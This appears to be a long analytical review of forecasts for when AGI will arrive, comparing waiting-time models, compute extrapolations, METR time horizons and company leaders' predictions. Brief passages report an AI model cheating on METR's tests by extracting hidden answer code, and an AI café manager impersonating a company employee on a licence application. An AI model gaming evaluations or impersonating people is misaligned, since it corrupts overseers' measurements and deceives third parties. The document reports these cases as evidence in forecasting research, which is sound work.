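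Demski compares AI progress to water rising behind a dam. The water was an inch deep for years and is now several feet deep, and he can't see why the top should be so far off. Benson-Tilsen answers that the water rose because AI gained access to the stock of human writing. That access is now complete, so he thinks recent progress is weak evidence about future progress. Demski thinks most of the gains from that writing are still to come. He also thinks it could lead to a further breakthrough if AI becomes able to gather every published insight about AI and use them all together.

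By the end of the dialogue, Demski had lowered his probability of superintelligence by 2030 from 60% to 50% and then to about 30%. He had tried to spell out what would have to happen, and concluded that either one or two more changes in training would have to be enough, or scale alone would have to succeed before the money ran out around 2028. Even so, his 30% is at least thirty times Benson-Tilsen's figure. He also admits that his median is decades away after he talks to Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after he talks to Kokotajlo. A well-informed person's forecast wouldn't shift that much if the evidence were strong.

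### Waiting for several ideas in a row

Benson-Tilsen suggests modelling the date with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes how long you have to wait for the last of *k* events that come one after another at random, at a steady average rate. The numbers below are an illustration and aren't his. Suppose AGI needs *k* more ideas, in order, and each takes ten years on average. The chance that all of them have come within *t* years is

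P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−t/10) × [1 + (t/10) + (t/10)²/2! + … + (t/10)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

Everything after the minus sign is the chance that fewer than *k* ideas have come. Over 15 years we would expect 1.5 ideas on average, with a 22.3% chance of getting none and a 33.5% chance of getting exactly one. The chance of having enough ideas by then is therefore 44% if AGI needs two, but only about 2% if it needs five.

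| Ideas still needed | Median wait | Chance within 15 years | Chance within 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 years | 78% | over 99% |
| 2 | 17 years | 44% | 98% |
| 3 | 27 years | 19% | 94% |
| 5 | 47 years | 2% | 71% |
| 10 | 97 years | under 0.001% | 8% |

Each extra idea adds about ten years to the median. With five ideas, the median is 47 years from December 2026, or about 2073, which is inside the window of 2066 to 2076. Going from two ideas to five nearly triples the median wait, but it cuts the chance of arrival within 15 years by a factor of more than twenty.

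Since nobody knows how many ideas are missing, a forecaster has to spread the probability over several values of *k*. Putting 15% on two missing ideas and 85% on five gives a median of about 43 years and a chance of AGI within 15 years of 0.15 × 44.2% + 0.85 × 1.9%, or about 8%, which is within Benson-Tilsen's range of 3% to 10%. Four-fifths of that 8% comes from the two-idea case. With the same model and pace of discovery, a forecaster who thought two and five equally likely would get a 23% chance within 15 years and a median of about 30 years.

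This mixture puts about 67% of the probability between 15 and 60 years from the start, where Benson-Tilsen puts only 40% to 45%. To match him, we have to allow for many more missing ideas. Weights of 15% on two ideas, 50% on five and 35% on ten give about an 8% chance that AGI arrives in the first 15 years, a 46% chance that it arrives in the next 45, and a median of 56 years, or 2079 if the count starts in 2023. His forecast therefore fits a belief that there is perhaps a one-in-three chance that AGI is about ten deep ideas away. Other combinations would fit too, and some of the probability he puts on late dates comes from disasters and bans instead of missing ideas.

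Nobody can observe *k*, because nobody can list ideas that haven't been had yet. Even afterwards, people will disagree about which advances were deep ideas and which were just good engineering. Waiting doesn't help much. If ten years pass without AGI, the forecaster who gave a 15% chance to two ideas should lower it only to about 12%, because even two ideas would often take longer than ten years.

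The pace of new ideas is also a guess. Benson-Tilsen would adjust the model's timeline according to how many people are doing original research. If ideas came twice as fast, every wait in the table would halve, and five ideas would take about 23 years. That would move the median from the 2070s to around 2050. Benson-Tilsen doubts that AI will speed up the important research by much more than a factor of two, but a doubling would be enough for this shift if it came soon and lasted.

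The assumption that the ideas must come in order matters even more. Suppose instead that the five ideas don't depend on one another and that separate groups look for all of them at once, with each idea still taking ten years on average. AGI then arrives when the last of the five is found. The median falls from 47 years to about 20, and the chance within 15 years rises from 2% to 28%. Some ideas about intelligence surely do build on others, but a forecast of AGI in the 2070s holds only if nearly all the missing ideas must be found one after another, or if there are many more than five.

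### Yann LeCun and the wrong route

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also thinks that language models won't reach human-level intelligence. He argues that learning to predict text doesn't teach a system how the physical world behaves, and that without this knowledge it can't plan well, because planning requires predicting the results of different actions. He wants researchers to build "world models" instead. These would learn from video and other sensory data to predict what happens next in broad terms, leaving out unpredictable details, and would use those predictions to choose actions.

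LeCun's dates could be much earlier than Benson-Tilsen's, because LeCun already has a replacement in mind. If it works, only one or two big ideas may be missing, and the waiting-time model gives a median of 17 years for two ideas. His argument supports a distant date only if his replacement also fails or needs a long series of further discoveries.

Benson-Tilsen would probably see world models as another of the things people say are all we still need. A commenter on the dialogue similarly suggested that systems that generate moving three-dimensional scenes are one of the few remaining pieces of a general intelligence. Benson-Tilsen found this implausible because people's ability to imagine scenes probably grows out of something more general, and building it in separately would miss what makes it powerful.

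## The case for several decades: slow diffusion, hard everyday skills and past rates of progress

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil (2025) gives a median of about 20 years, or 2045, for AI that can do all remote work, with a 30% chance that it takes ten years or less. He doesn't think anyone has to discover a theory of intelligence before general AI can arrive. He expects more computing power to keep producing new abilities, as it has for a decade. But he thinks many abilities are still missing, and that spending on chips will stop growing so fast before AI has all of them.

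AI that could do any remote job would be close to AGI, so even this well-known long forecast falls two decades before the window of 2066 to 2076. Erdil expected large economic effects to come later. He debated their timing with Matthew Barnett, then a colleague at Epoch AI, in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, released on 28 March 2025. Erdil thought it would take about 35 years, until around 2060, for economic growth to stay above 5% a year, roughly double the current American rate. Barnett expected this in 10 to 15 years.

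Erdil has repeatedly moved his forecast earlier. In November 2023 he thought AI able to do any remote job was 40 years away. In the debate he said 30 years, and a month later he wrote 20. Barnett asked whether someone who keeps revising in the same direction should revise further. Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to show a bias. He said revenue had been the most informative surprise, since in 2023 he had thought a leading AI company might take ten years to earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year by May 2026.

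### How long fast growth can last

People who expect AGI soon often extrapolate from five years of AI progress. Erdil questions what they are extrapolating. No benchmark measures how much of the world's remote work AI can do, and the share of income that goes to workers has moved so little that extending its trend puts AGI a century or more away. He prefers to extrapolate the revenue of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry. He estimates that employers worldwide pay about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely, and treats that as the revenue at which AI would be doing all of that work.

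At its past growth rate, Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. In his preferred projection, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He says the exact figure isn't crucial, because any slowdown would put the date several decades away.

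A simplified calculation suggests that the figure matters a lot. Suppose revenue must double seven more times and the first doubling takes a year.

| Fall in the growth rate after each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
| 20% | 15 years |
| 30% | 26 years |
| 50% | 127 years |

A mild slowdown adds only a few years, so Erdil's forecast depends on a fairly sharp one. So far AI companies' sales have sped up, which is the opposite of what he predicted. According to 80,000 Hours, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised 700% in the six months to mid-2026, though that pace can't last long.

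The $20 trillion threshold also depends on AI costing about as much as the people it replaces. Erdil defends this assumption by noting that computers' advantage over people shrinks as tasks become more like ordinary work. Computers are billions of times faster at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at jobs such as researching a question online. He calculated in 2025 that the industry earned only about $10,000 a year per high-end chip, close to the world's average output per person, and that revenue per chip hadn't risen since ChatGPT came out.

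Newer evidence goes against Erdil's estimate. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the tasks METR uses to measure how long a job AI can complete. According to 80,000 Hours, the group found that AI's cost stayed at around 3% of a person's even as the tasks got longer. If that held for all remote work, AI could do $20 trillion worth of it for $600 billion. It probably won't, because METR's tasks are mostly tidy software problems, which AI handles best. But the true revenue threshold could still be several times lower than Erdil's.

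Erdil also estimates how many chips the world would need. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, all human brains together do about 10^25. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could do 4 × 10^21, the equivalent of four million brains. He projects that falling prices and spending of $10 trillion a year would bring the total to 10^26 in 20 years. The world's AI computing capacity currently triples every year, and at that pace it would match all human brains by about 2032. But the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only 20% a year. By 2030, AI will also use so much of the world's chip production that it can't keep growing by taking supply from phones and games.

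This calculation is about replacing everyone at once. A company with enough chips for a few thousand copies of a system that could do any remote job would already have AGI. Scarce chips are a better argument for a late date if AGI itself depends on much larger training runs, as Erdil believes.

### Counting the abilities that are left

Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the automation company Mechanize with Erdil, roughly compared AI's progress with the growth in computing power when Patel interviewed them both. Over about ten years, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In that time AI acquired three broad abilities, or about one for every three orders of magnitude: playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning. Besiroglu thinks computing power may grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before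 AI takes up a sizeable share of the world's output, which would be enough for about one more ability.

In the debate, Barnett used the same kind of count to argue for an earlier date. If only three or four abilities are missing, and they arrive about as quickly as the last three did, AI could have them all in 10 to 15 years. Erdil agreed that one more would probably arrive by 2030, but guessed that it wouldn't be *agency*, the ability to carry out a plan and change it when something goes wrong. He also expects the list of missing abilities to grow. For example, people used to say that AI would transform the economy once it could answer common-sense questions about moving objects around. AI has since become much better at those questions, but other weaknesses now hold it back.

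Neither has a principled way to count. "Language" is one item on the list, but someone in 2010 might have listed translation, summarising and conversation separately. The count does support the more modest conclusion that if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030 and progress depends on computing power, progress will slow after that.

Erdil expects agency to be especially hard because of *Moravec's paradox*. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His explanation was that seeing and moving have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought over perhaps a hundred thousand.

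Erdil (2024) argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that where people still do better than AI, the brain must be using better algorithms, because leading AI systems already use at least as much computing power as a brain and far more data. Those algorithms should be best for skills that evolved long ago and mattered most for survival and reproduction. One sign of such a skill is that people hardly differ in it. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's, but some mathematicians may well be ten times as productive as others. Erdil therefore expects the skills we call easy, because nearly everyone has them, to be the hardest for AI.

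On this basis Erdil predicted that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of science fairly early, and the work of plumbers, surgeons and car mechanics late. But those late jobs are physical, so the paradox supports a late date for capable robots more than for AGI. To argue that remote work will also be automated late, he has to count agency and common sense among the old, highly evolved skills. That's plausible, since other animals pursue goals too, but it is a further guess.

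The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. He says nobody has ever tested it. In his view, it seems true because researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, and the many that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. He also considers it a poor guide to future progress. Recognising objects was a standard example of something computers couldn't do, until deep learning made them much better at it around 2012. Narayanan thinks reasoning in open-ended fields such as law is also hard for AI, so he isn't arguing that AGI will come early. But if he is right about the paradox, Erdil loses one of his main reasons for thinking that agency will come late.

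### Whether agency is improving

Erdil also had direct evidence that agency was lagging. In one puzzle, a language model must find a password in one of 16 numbered files and pays a dollar for each command. It is told that if a file is empty, all lower-numbered files are empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, but in early 2025 even models trained for complex reasoning opened files at random. Anthropic's Claude spent days stuck in a cave in the video game *Pokémon Red*, although it could probably have told a human player how to get out.

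Erdil and Barnett agreed about these failures but not about how long they would last. Barnett expected AI to solve this whole class of puzzle within a few years, because it had quickly mastered almost every test that people had set. He suggested recording people at work, training models on the recordings until they could do some tasks, and then letting them practise and learn from their successes. Erdil thought this was the most promising approach. He thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens (fragments of text) showing models making and following plans could easily be enough. Nobody has that data, and he didn't know how much it would cost to produce. This is still a large concession, because it means companies might be able to close a gap left by evolution by paying for data.

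Erdil said he would change his mind if he saw rapid improvement on a measure of agency that he trusted, such as playing unfamiliar games. Since then, AI agents have begun to complete long software projects, at least when the results are easy to check. Partly for this reason, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

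AI is doing less well at messier work. 80,000 Hours describes a café in Stockholm where an AI called Mona manages two baristas. Mona arranged the electricity supply and usually orders the food on time. But it also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook, and impersonated an employee of the company running the experiment while applying for an alcohol licence. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. In a simulated vending-machine business, the best models now finish with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier. The test's designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000.

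Agency is clearly improving, which weakens Erdil's claim that there was no trend to extrapolate. But nobody has a way to measure whether the gap between AI's performance on messy work and on tidy work is narrowing or widening.

### Invention, products and adoption

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues for slow change on different grounds. They think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, and will take decades to have its full effect. They separate the invention of new methods and abilities from innovation, which turns these into products, and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. A language model is an invention and an AI code editor is a product. In the slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan's example of early adoption is people building simple apps for themselves.

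Each stage moves at its own pace, and extra computing power mostly speeds up the first. A hospital still has to test a diagnostic system, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan's favourite examples are factory electricity, which took 40 years to replace steam, and Waymo's self-driving cars, which the company began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. Waymo is an imperfect example, because for much of that time the cars weren't good enough.

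Figures from 2026 suggest that companies are buying AI quickly but getting results more slowly. 80,000 Hours expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning more than $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. That is very fast growth for any new product, but $200 billion is only 1% of Erdil's $20 trillion.

Software shows the gap between activity and results most clearly. Anthropic says Claude now writes 80% of the code the company adds to its products and systems, and that each employee ships eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. But its models aren't improving eight times as fast. On the company's own index of AI ability, progress jumped with a model called Mythos Preview and then returned to its earlier pace over the next two months, even though staff were using Mythos in their research. More code helps only until something else, such as chips or good judgement about what to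 try, limits progress.

Similarly, AI does better on individual tasks than on whole projects. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found that in late 2025 AI succeeded at over 70% of text-based work tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Yet AI was failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, according to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026).

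These figures come from different tests, but both could be true. If a project consists of ten tasks and AI has an independent 70% chance of completing each, it will complete the whole project about 3% of the time. At 95% per task, that rises to about 60%. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 AI will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 88% to 97% of the time. AI could therefore be of little use on whole projects for years and then become useful quite suddenly, so slow adoption now is weak evidence of slow adoption later.

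Slow adoption delays the economic effects of AGI, but not AGI itself. A laboratory could build AGI in 2035, and most hospitals and courts could still be deciding how to use it in 2050. Economic growth might not pass 5% until even later.

Adoption can affect when AGI is invented through money and through feedback. Customers help pay for research and training, which at the moment is making AGI arrive sooner. Feedback matters because an AI can play millions of games of chess and find out immediately which ones it won, but it can't quickly learn which of millions of legal arguments were good. Narayanan suggests that this lack of quick, accurate feedback may limit AI's legal reasoning, and that its medical reasoning may be limited by how much anyone yet knows about medicine. If so, AI may get better at such work only through slow use and research in the real world. This part of his view, unlike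 the history of electricity, is an argument for a late AGI.

### What seventy years without success imply

An *outside view* forecast of AGI is based only on how long people have been trying to build it, not on how AI works. The simplest version uses a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has failed to happen in *n* attempts, the chance that it happens on the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). The rule follows from assuming at the start that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and then adjusting for the failures.

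AI became a field in 1956, so by 2026 it had gone 70 years without producing AGI. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of AGI next year is 1 in 72. The chance that it arrives within the next *m* years is *m*/(*m* + 71), which reaches 50% after 71 years, in 2097. The same formula gives a 12% chance within ten years, 36% by 2066 and 41% by 2076.

Applied in 1956, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten, which is clearly too high. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, corrects this by choosing the first year's chance separately, based on how often comparably ambitious projects and major developments have succeeded. His central figure is 1 in 300. If the first year's chance is 1 in *k*, the chance after *n* years without success is 1/(*k*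 + *n*), and Laplace's rule is the case where *k* is 2. With Davidson's figure, the chance next year falls to 1 in 370, and the median wait rises to 369 years.

That makes AGI look extremely remote only because it treats 1960, when few people worked on AI, as an attempt equal to 2026. If each year of one researcher's work counts as an attempt instead, Laplace's rule gives even odds of success by the time the total amount of work has doubled. A field that has been growing by 10% a year doubles its total in about seven years, so the median would be around 2033 instead of 2097.

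Counting every unit of computing power as a separate attempt at AGI would make its arrival seem far too likely. The largest training runs grew about a billionfold in a decade, so the chance of the decade passing without AGI would have been one in a billion. Davidson avoids this problem by treating equal percentage increases in computing power as equal attempts.

A rough version counts each tenfold increase as one attempt. After nine failures, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 11 chance of success in the next tenfold increase and a 23% to 29% chance over the next three or four, which Besiroglu thinks may be all that are left. Starting the count earlier adds failures and lowers the odds. With 20 failures, the chance over the next three or four would be about 13% to 16%.

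In 2021, Davidson combined several ways of counting into a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. Counting only calendar years, with his starting figure of 1 in 300, would have given about 4%. He meant these numbers as a starting point, to be adjusted for evidence about AI itself, and he published them before ChatGPT existed.

A forecast based on computing power also spreads the chance of AGI unevenly over time. Attempts are coming quickly now but will slow once spending can't keep growing at this pace, so Erdil and Barnett both expect the chance of AGI to be concentrated in the near future. Erdil said in 2025 that AGI was probably more likely to arrive in the next five years than in any later five-year period, even though his median estimate was decades away.

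## The case for arrival within about ten years

Like Erdil and Barnett, Carl Shulman expects the chance of AGI to be highest while computing power is growing fast, as he argued in a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to create AGI, but he thinks we can set rough limits. The amount a fruit fly's brain performs in a minute is surely too little, and the amount needed to rerun evolution by brute force is almost surely enough. Many orders of magnitude lie in between, and someone with no better information should spread the probability evenly over them.

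The chance of AGI in any one year then depends on how much of that range the field crosses that year. Shulman cited Epoch AI's figures for the computing power used in machine learning, which has grown by perhaps 24 orders of magnitude since 1952. A little more than half of that growth took until 2010, and the rest took about 13 years. He expected the current scale-up to cover about half of the remaining range in ten years or so, so he put about half of his probability on AGI arriving during it, assuming people can build AGI at all.

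Suppose, as an invented example, that ten orders of magnitude remained in mid-2023, that each was equally likely to contain the required amount, and that the field crosses half of one every year until mid-2033. AGI would then have a 5% chance of arriving in each of those years. Shulman calls the fast growth "a one-time thing" because companies will eventually run out of existing chip factories to switch to AI and physicists to hire away from physics. After that, further growth depends on the economy and the population expanding. If the pace then falls to one order of magnitude a decade, the chance of AGI arriving falls to 1% a year.

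AGI hadn't arrived by December 2026, so we remove the 17.5% probability assigned to the years that have passed and scale up the rest. This gives a 44% chance of arrival within the next ten years, a median of 2042 and a 12% chance of arrival between 2066 and 2076. Shulman's argument therefore makes an early date likely enough to plan for, but more likely than not only if the required amount is towards the low end of the range.

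Shulman gives two reasons for thinking that it is. The first is that the human brain looks much like a scaled-up primate brain, according to the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts across many species. It is more than three times as large as a chimpanzee's and learns through a longer childhood, which is like training a bigger model for longer. The second is that weaknesses sceptics called fundamental, such as failing to work out what a pronoun refers to, have repeatedly disappeared as models grew. But the brain that evolution scaled up already learnt well from little data. Benson-Tilsen doubts that AI researchers have anything equivalent, and more computing power won't settle whether they do.

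### Reading a date off the brain

Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts. She used the brain and evolution as reference points, or "anchors", for the computation that training would need. At 10^15 calculations a second, a brain does about 10^24 calculations in its first thirty years, while all of evolution took about 10^41. Cotra put most of her probability on estimates in between, based on the training that a neural network as powerful as a brain would need. Those estimates depend heavily on whether the network can learn from short tasks or has to act for months before it gets feedback.

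Next she projected how much computation a developer could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed about as often. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years until it reached a fixed share of the economy. Over ten years, these trends would multiply the effective computation a developer could afford by 16 × 16 × 32, or about 8,000.

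The last step compares the two to estimate, for each year, the chance that developers can build the AI. That chance is the share of the probability that falls at or below what they can afford, and it passes 50% in the early 2050s.

A median built from this many guesses can't be precise. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on the timeline. Cotra soon moved her estimate earlier. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had lowered her bar for transformative AI, become more hopeful about training on short tasks, and seen the field move faster than she expected.

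In his 2026 look back at the report, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander credits Cotra with predicting the current boom but calls a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. He writes that the dates under discussion now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that only people who expect current methods to fail still give later ones. That is true of the people who argue about timelines online, but it leaves out the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median expert's forecast implies a date of about 2057.

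### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures something closer to everyday work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for the tasks the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the model the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long the people took, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon refers to human working time, so a model with a one-hour horizon may finish an hour-long task in minutes.

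| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four readings come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. METR's correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

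From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates are closer to four months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which models practise on problems and learn from their scores. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of training. Once it is a large share, that spending can't grow much faster than total training spending, so the writer expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. Even so, the writer's median estimate for the arrival of AGI was only three years away.

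METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours can't be measured reliably with the tasks behind these figures. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains why in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The set contains few very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought that was much too low.

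Cheating also makes the time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities kept improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. They had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

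### From sixteen hours to a working year

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long as 16 hours, so the horizon would have to double about seven times to reach that length. The count below starts in March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview.

| Doubling time | Time for seven doublings | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 28 months | July 2028 |
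| 7 months | 49 months | April 2030 |

The starting point makes little difference. If the true horizon in March was only 4 hours, the dates move 8 or 14 months later. If the threshold is a task that takes a person ten years instead of one, the dates become August 2029 and March 2032. While the trend lasts, almost no threshold gives a date beyond the early 2030s. A date in the 2060s depends on the trend breaking, or on a very long horizon still falling well short of AGI.

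The second argument has good grounds, because a job isn't one long task. METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear goals and mostly automatic scoring. An employee also has to deal with colleagues and decide what is worth doing. Most employees would also lose their jobs if they succeeded only 50% of the time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* discusses the objection that the tasks are unrealistic, but also quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calling METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

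OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, released in November 2026, estimates how often coding agents completed the company's research tasks on their own.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A model with a true 16-hour horizon would succeed at well over half of both groups. If we assume, as METR's curve does, that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles, these figures imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon doubled about every five months, and at that pace it would reach 2,000 hours in late 2030. This is a rough calculation from two groups of tasks, but it suggests that messy work delays AI by a couple of years, not decades, if the trend continues.

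Ramez Naam draws a very different conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), partly because he looks at the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He finds that it grew far more slowly inside OpenAI from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict, and that the gap is widening. The rough method above gives a similar result, with an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, although both figures lie well outside the range that OpenAI reported. Some progress may be hidden, since researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents improve. But if reliability is growing this slowly, the dates in the early 2030s are too early for any job where mistakes have serious consequences.

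Scores on harder tests are also low. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models on work in fields such as chip design, law and finance, and the best model scored 12%. They designed the test to be hard for today's best models, so the score mostly shows that a lot is left to do. It doesn't show how long that will take.

### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project first forecasts the arrival of an *automated coder*, which is narrower than AGI. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate its arrival date by simulating the growth of "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. The estimated date is when effective compute reaches the level an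 automated coder needs.

Choosing that level is the hard part. The first version of the model used METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the horizon will start doubling faster and faster, and the answer can change the forecast date a great deal. In August 2026 the forecasters added two other methods, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

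*Coding uplift* is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters track uplift minus one and assume it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

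Estimates of the present uplift vary widely. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, put it at 4 on average. Keeping Kokotajlo's other two numbers, the date would be:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
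| 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The doubling time is more doubtful. If it were ten months instead of five, Kokotajlo's starting figure would give a date of early 2030, and the smallest starting figure would give early 2034. The evidence for five months comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which staff reported that their uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Lifland and colleagues think employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. They point out that a constant bias wouldn't affect the trend much, but the bias may well have grown as enthusiasm for AI did.

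In the revenue method, forecasters start with the leading AI developer's past sales. Its annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points its models gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The forecasters extend this pattern, adjust it for an expected slowdown in sales, and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder.

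All three methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo counts as a reason for more confidence. It is a weak reason because the same three people chose the numbers for every method, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. All three methods also assume that the rapid growth of the past few years will continue in some form.

The forecasters then adjusted the results by their own judgement. These are their dates for an automated coder as of August 2026.

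| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland gives a 10% chance that even an automated coder won't exist until after October 2070. He set his dates later than the model's because the model may contain undiscovered mistakes and good training data may run short. Halstead also thinks the model is overconfident. He suspects that AI coders' poor judgement and untrustworthy behaviour could do more than a lack of technical skill to keep companies from relying on them.

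The forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible and that no government slows it down, so an unconditional forecast would be later. They also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* records that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and by August it was November 2027. Events have been somewhat slower than *AI 2027* predicted. An automated coder is also not AGI, since AI would still have to learn everything else that experts do. How quickly that follows depends mostly on how much AI can speed up AI research.

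### What the heads of AI companies expect

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. In the second half of 2026 he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that it would take two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029 (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*). He means AI with human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, a fairly demanding definition (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). In April he had said that AI still couldn't keep learning from experience, had trouble with memory and reasoned inconsistently, so he expects researchers to fix these problems within about three years.

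Dario Amodei's latest forecast depends on scaling laws, the observed pattern by which models improve predictably with more computing power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei (2026) writes that if these laws hold for "only a year or two longer", the likely result is what he calls powerful AI, or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". This implies a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028, about a year later than the 2026 or 2027 he gave in January 2025.

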